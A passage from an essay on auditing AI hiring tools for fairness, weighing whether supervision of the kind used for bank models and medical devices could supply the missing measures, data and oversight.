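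An auditor without sensitive data therefore lacks the most important input to a fairness test. The best way to check the provider's substitute test requires the kind of access that providers most resist giving. The experiments used simple models, so the results could differ for a CV tool. As an easy precaution, the auditor can mix fictional applications with known answers into the provider's test run and check that their results come back unchanged.

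### Can supervision build what is missing?

Banks and device makers also started without settled measures. Bank supervisors introduced their standard backtest in 1996, and the ECB still found banks interpreting the same rules differently two decades later. Guidance on clinical evidence for medical software came only in 2020, long after outside assessment began. On this view, regulators should start supervising AI and let the measures develop.

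That argument is persuasive for the supply chain. EU capital rules already give vendors of bank models a reason to cooperate, and firm demands from AI authorities could have the same effect on model suppliers. Supervisors could also make fairness figures comparable by defining "qualified" and setting how many cases a test needs. But legislators and courts have to decide how many qualified people in Group A should lose a place to make selection rates equal, because supervisors can't learn that from experience.

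To learn about unobserved outcomes, an authority could persuade employers to interview some rejected applicants at random and pool the results. The evidence would gradually improve, although job performance would remain unknown for almost everyone. The limits on sensitive data are legal, so practice alone won't remove them, but regulators could decide who qualifies as a trusted third party, as He and colleagues suggest. More experience would still not create a reserve for the applicants whom a tool wrongly rejects in the meantime.

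The argument also assumes there is a supervisor, which most AI providers lack. Banking measures improved because authorities kept reading validation files and comparing them. Failures in the older sectors were also hard to overlook. Surgeons noticed that PIP's implants ruptured, and JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion. A CV tool that rejects thousands of good applicants causes no such visible failure, so authorities will learn about it only if they investigate.
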